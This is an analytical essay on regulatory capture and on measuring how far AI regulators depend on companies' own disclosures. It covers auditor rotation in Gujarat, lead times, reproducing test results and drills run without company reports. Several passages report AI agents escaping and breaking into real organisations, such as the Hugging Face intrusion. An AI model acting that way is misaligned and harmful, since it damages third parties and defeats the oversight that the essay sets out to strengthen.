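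Suppose a regulator drops a plan to test companies' internal models. If an official dropped it in return for money or a job, that is bribery. If the companies argued openly against the plan and the regulator weighed their arguments against other evidence, that is ordinary lobbying. If every estimate of the plan's cost came from the companies and the regulator could no longer question those estimates, that is information capture. If the regulator used the companies' estimates because no others existed, said so, and checked what it could, that is honest dependence on whoever had the data.

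### How much evidence a charge of capture needs

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high standard of proof. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. explain what the public interest required, in terms that others could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

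A rule that benefits a company doesn't by itself show that the regulator relies too much on that company, because a good rule may also suit some companies. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the new federal railway commission could be made useful to the railways. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only what one lawyer expected.

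Moss and Carpenter describe a similar mistake about radio in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book. In 1927 the American radio regulator refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Later writers blamed the influence of existing stations, but listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture "exceptionally demanding". It cites their footnote admitting that probably no case meets it without controversy.

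Requiring proof of intent would also exclude accidental information capture, which Wagner thinks is possible. A regulator could depend on companies for nearly everything it knows and still not count as captured under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Measuring dependence is therefore more practical, because it doesn't require proving anyone's motives.

Even proven capture varies in degree. Suppose a rule has benefits worth 10 and costs of 4, for a net gain of 6. If industry influence reduces the gain by 2, the public is still better off with the rule, and Carpenter and Moss call the capture weak. If it reduces the gain by 7, the rule does more harm than good, and the capture is strong. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so the usual remedy is to repair the regulator rather than abolish it.

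### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that dependence can corrupt information and that a regulator can counter this. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit an environmental audit every year, and each normally chooses and pays its own auditor.

The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years with the same factory and let the regulator disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements because the fee was too low to cover them.

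Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's regulator. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
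- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers also repeated readings at some factories under the old system, which let them compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

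| | Factory chooses and pays the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that independent engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but the independent engineers found that 59% did.

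Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the rules, not from better auditors. The factories responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat visits or the higher pay. The new system also reduced false reports but didn't end them. And the regulator already punished polluters. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Without such penalties, more accurate reports might have changed little.

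The six AI companies that agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 will choose and pay them, as Gujarat's factories did. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a levy on the companies and repeat a fifth of their tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can audit a frontier model. A repeat test also needs the same version of the model, which the company may have replaced. The regulator would therefore have to require companies to keep each tested version.

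### Who told the regulator first?

The simplest measure of dependence is the share of hazards that a regulator first learned of from an independent channel:

independent share = hazards first learned of independently / all hazards the regulator learned of

If a regulator learned of 20 hazards in a year, 3 of them from victims, staff or outside researchers, its independent share is 15%. A share this low may only mean that companies report promptly. If companies report within two days and outsiders usually need ten, the companies will almost always be first, even if the outsiders would have found every hazard on their own. The share would rise if companies reported more slowly, so it is a poor target.

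To help separate the two explanations, the regulator can also count all the hazards that outsiders found without the company's help, whether or not they were first. If outsiders later found 12 more of the 20 hazards by themselves, their total would be 15, or 75%, and the regulator would have learned of most of the hazards even if the companies had said nothing. If outsiders found only the original three, the regulator would have missed the other 17 without the companies' reports.

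A discovery is independent only if it did not start from the company's announcement. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller discovered that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face in May, but it is doubtful that this counts as independent, because he already knew from OpenAI that its agents had escaped.

With so few hazards, the share can change a lot by chance. The 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 20 runs from about 3% to 38%, so a change from 15% to 25% the next year would be weak evidence of a real change. A regulator could also raise its share by counting many trivial complaints from the public, so it should report serious hazards separately.

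### The spread of lead times

A lead time is the number of days between outsiders noticing a hazard and the company reporting it, and it is negative if the company reported first. A regulator should look at all its lead times, because an average can hide the usual pattern. Suppose five hazards had lead times of −20, −2, −1, +4 and +60 days. The company was first in three of the five cases, but the average is about +8 days, which wrongly suggests that the regulator usually knew first. The median is −1 day, and the average is positive only because of the hazard with the 60-day lead.

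Hazards that the company never reports have no exact lead time, but the regulator can still include them. If a company has said nothing 200 days after an outside warning, the lead time is at least +200 days. If the company reported a hazard 200 days ago and no outsider has found it since, the lead time is at most −200 days. Adding one hazard of each kind to the five above brings in the cases that matter most and leaves the median at −1 day.

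A regulator that counts vague rumours as first notice can make its lead times look better than they are, so it should decide in advance what qualifies. A lead time can also be near zero when the company and the outsiders were both very late, so the regulator should record when the hazard began, if it can find out, and when it acted.

### Rerunning the company's tests

A regulator that accepts a company's test results should know how many of them it has confirmed. Suppose it relied on 40 results in a company's report, reran 10 of the tests and got the same result for 8. It has tried to confirm 25% of the 40 results and has confirmed 20%. It needs both figures, because it would also have confirmed 20% if it had rerun all 40 tests and got a different result for 32.

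The regulator should choose at random which results to rerun. Otherwise it may pick the easy ones or let the company suggest them. If 4 of the 40 results are wrong, a random check of 8 has a 61% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. After two such reports, the chance is 85%. A company that expected these checks would have good reason to correct its mistakes before submitting the report.

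A reproduced result can still be wrong. If a regulator reruns a hacking test with the same small token budget the company used, it will get the same low score. It should repeat some tests exactly, to check the company's honesty, and run others with a larger budget or different tools, to check the conclusion. The share of results reproduced also doesn't account for tests that the company left out of its report.

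Regulators in California and New York would score close to zero on this measure. Kwon and Casper note that neither state's law provides a way to independently verify what companies disclose about their internal models.

### Who sets the terms?

The terms of access matter as much as the number of tests. For each test or review, a regulator can ask who decides:

- which version of the model the testers get, and when;
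- which tests they run and for how long;
- what they may publish;
- whether their access continues;
- how much they earn, and who pays.

The regulator can count how many of these the company controls, but the count can mislead because some matter far more than others. In April 2026, Britain's AISI chose its own tests of Mythos Preview, published the results and was funded by the government. But Anthropic controlled access, and in September it released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first. Legal powers can mislead too. The European Commission has had extensive powers to examine models since August, but they don't make it independent until it uses them.

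In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the same step. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) says that at most laboratories, an outsider who disagrees with the company can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

They suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A regulator could ask for this number from any company that uses outside evaluators. Zero might mean that the company ignores its evaluators, or that they found nothing worth changing, so the regulator would also need to read the objections.

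### A drill with the company's reports removed

The other measures describe how a regulator learned of past hazards. The regulator can run a drill to find out what it could notice if a company stayed silent. Staff take a past case, remove everything the company reported and give the remaining evidence to analysts who did not work on the case. The analysts receive the evidence in the order it arrived, and at each date they write down whether they think there is a hazard, which model is responsible and what they would do next.

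The staff who prepare the file must also remove anything written because of the company's announcement, such as news stories and later research. They should leave in the irrelevant complaints and rumours that reached the regulator at the time. Some files should contain no hazard, because analysts who know that every file contains one are likely to report one even when the evidence is weak.

Suppose the analysts receive six files with a hazard and six without, find four of the hazards, and raise one false alarm. Their detection rate is 67% and their false alarm rate is 17%. The regulator should also compare the dates, because an analyst who finds the hazard only on the last page has not gained the regulator any time.

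Hindsight is the main weakness of such a drill. Analysts may recognise a famous case, and the person who prepares the file knows which facts turned out to matter. Changing the names and dates helps a little, but it is better to use lesser-known cases or invented ones that another team has planted among real reports. Even a perfect score would show only that analysts can spot the kinds of hazard that somebody eventually discovered.

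The drill is still worth running because it can reveal a missing step. Analysts who received the Hugging Face file up to 17 July would probably conclude that an AI agent had broken in but could not say whose it was. The obvious next step is to send the technical traces to every large provider, and the drill would show whether the regulator has anyone who could do that.

### The measures applied to six cases

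The table applies the measures to two AI cases and the four older ones. The last column is a judgement about what a drill would probably find, because nobody has run one on these cases.

| Case | First notice | Lead time | Were the company's results reproduced? | Who set the terms? | Likely result of a drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | The press, from a leaked company draft | +12 days; unknown for American officials | AISI ran its own tests; EU bodies had no access | Anthropic | Missed: the trend pointed to 2027 or later |
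| Hugging Face intrusion | The victim, without the provider's name | +4 or +5 days for the general warning; none for the provider's name | No public sign of it | OpenAI, which could redact the outside review | An AI intruder, but not whose |
| Vioxx | Merck | About −14 months | The FDA did not repeat the trial | Merck designed and ran the trials | Possibly found in health records after two or three years of sales |
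| Volkswagen | University engineers | Almost +16 months | Yes: California's laboratory also got clean results | Regulators, but with a predictable test | The pollution, but not the software |
| 737 MAX | The Lion Air crash | Positive, but without a clear date for Boeing's report | Rarely: the FAA had delegated most of the checks | Largely Boeing, under powers the FAA had delegated | Nothing before the first crash |
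| Iraq | British customs officers | About +15 months | Yes: inspectors' counts matched Iraq's | Iraq, through what it declared | The aim, but not the sites |

The Volkswagen and Iraq cases show that a regulator can reproduce results and still be misled. In both, the regulator's own measurements agreed with what it had been told, because Volkswagen had prepared for the test and Iraq had chosen what inspectors would count. A regulator that looked only at the share of results it had reproduced would have wrongly concluded that its oversight was working well.

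In the Vioxx case, the FDA received the important trial from Merck long before the first outside review, so the lead time is negative. But the FDA then took 22 months to change the label. Measuring who knew first can't detect this kind of failure, so the regulator also needs to record how long it took to act.

Some entries depend on how strictly one defines first notice. The nuclear inspectors did not learn where to look from the seizure at Heathrow. If only information that pointed to a site counts, Iraq's lead time shrinks from 15 months to weeks or a few months. The leak about Mythos Preview came from outsiders, but they found Anthropic's own draft, so it is a weak example of independence.

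Outsiders were first, at least in part, in five of the six cases, but these famous cases can't show how independent regulators usually are. A regulator has to calculate its independent share from every hazard it learned of, including routine ones that a company reported on time.

### How little data financial authorities collect

Many regulators could not calculate these measures today because they don't collect the data. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. About 120 of them answered questions about data:

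| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely financial firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Cyber risks related to AI | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| AI systems that cause markets to move together | 5% | 37% | 57% |

These authorities oversee banks and insurers that use AI, not the companies that develop it. But an authority that doesn't know which banks use a model can't tell which are exposed when the model turns out to be dangerous, and would have to ask the banks or the provider.

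Nearly half of the authorities said a shortage of skilled staff held back their own use of AI. And 48% used OpenAI's models, so a warning about those models could apply to their own systems as well as the banks'.

Participation in the survey was voluntary, and authorities with an interest in AI may have been more likely to answer, in which case the true figures are even lower. But the survey ended before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reported that regulators around the world had since asked banks whether their old computer systems were ready for such models. Some regulators may have started collecting data as a result, but if the data comes only from the banks, they would still depend on the firms they oversee.

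### The case for reliance

Companies know more about their models than anyone else, and a regulator that ignored their knowledge would make worse decisions. One EPA official quoted by Wagner feared that without industry's help the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on industries so complex that regulators need companies' specialised knowledge. Rules made with that knowledge may favour the companies, but the public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it unregulated.

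Some searches are practical only for the company. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic went through roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it later found a fourth. No regulator had those transcripts or the staff to read them. The fourth case is a good reason to have someone repeat part of the search.

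Rerunning every test that companies report would take a regulator too long. Suppose a company's report contains 40 results, and two people need a week to rerun each one. Rerunning them all would occupy the AI Office's entire 40-person safety unit for two weeks. If six companies each released a model every two months, the unit would need 72 weeks a year to repeat every test. Rerunning a random fifth would take just over 14 weeks, which is a lot but possible.

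AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because companies let them, and a company that expects a fine for every disclosure may disclose less. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before telling the public. A regulator that treated such reports as admissions of guilt might wait longer for the next one.

But a regulator can stay on good terms with companies and still check what they say. In Gujarat the new system still used private auditors, and independent engineers repeated only a fifth of their readings. An AI regulator could likewise accept most of a company's results and concentrate its extra checks on the ones that would change its decision if they were wrong. Moss and Carpenter's ways to prevent capture also include "devil's advocates", officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. At the FDA, such an official might have questioned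 whether naproxen could prevent four out of five heart attacks.

Companies will find these checks easier to accept if the regulator announces them in advance and applies them to everyone. A company has no reason to see a random check as an accusation if every provider is subject to them, but it will know it is under suspicion if the regulator starts checking only after becoming suspicious.
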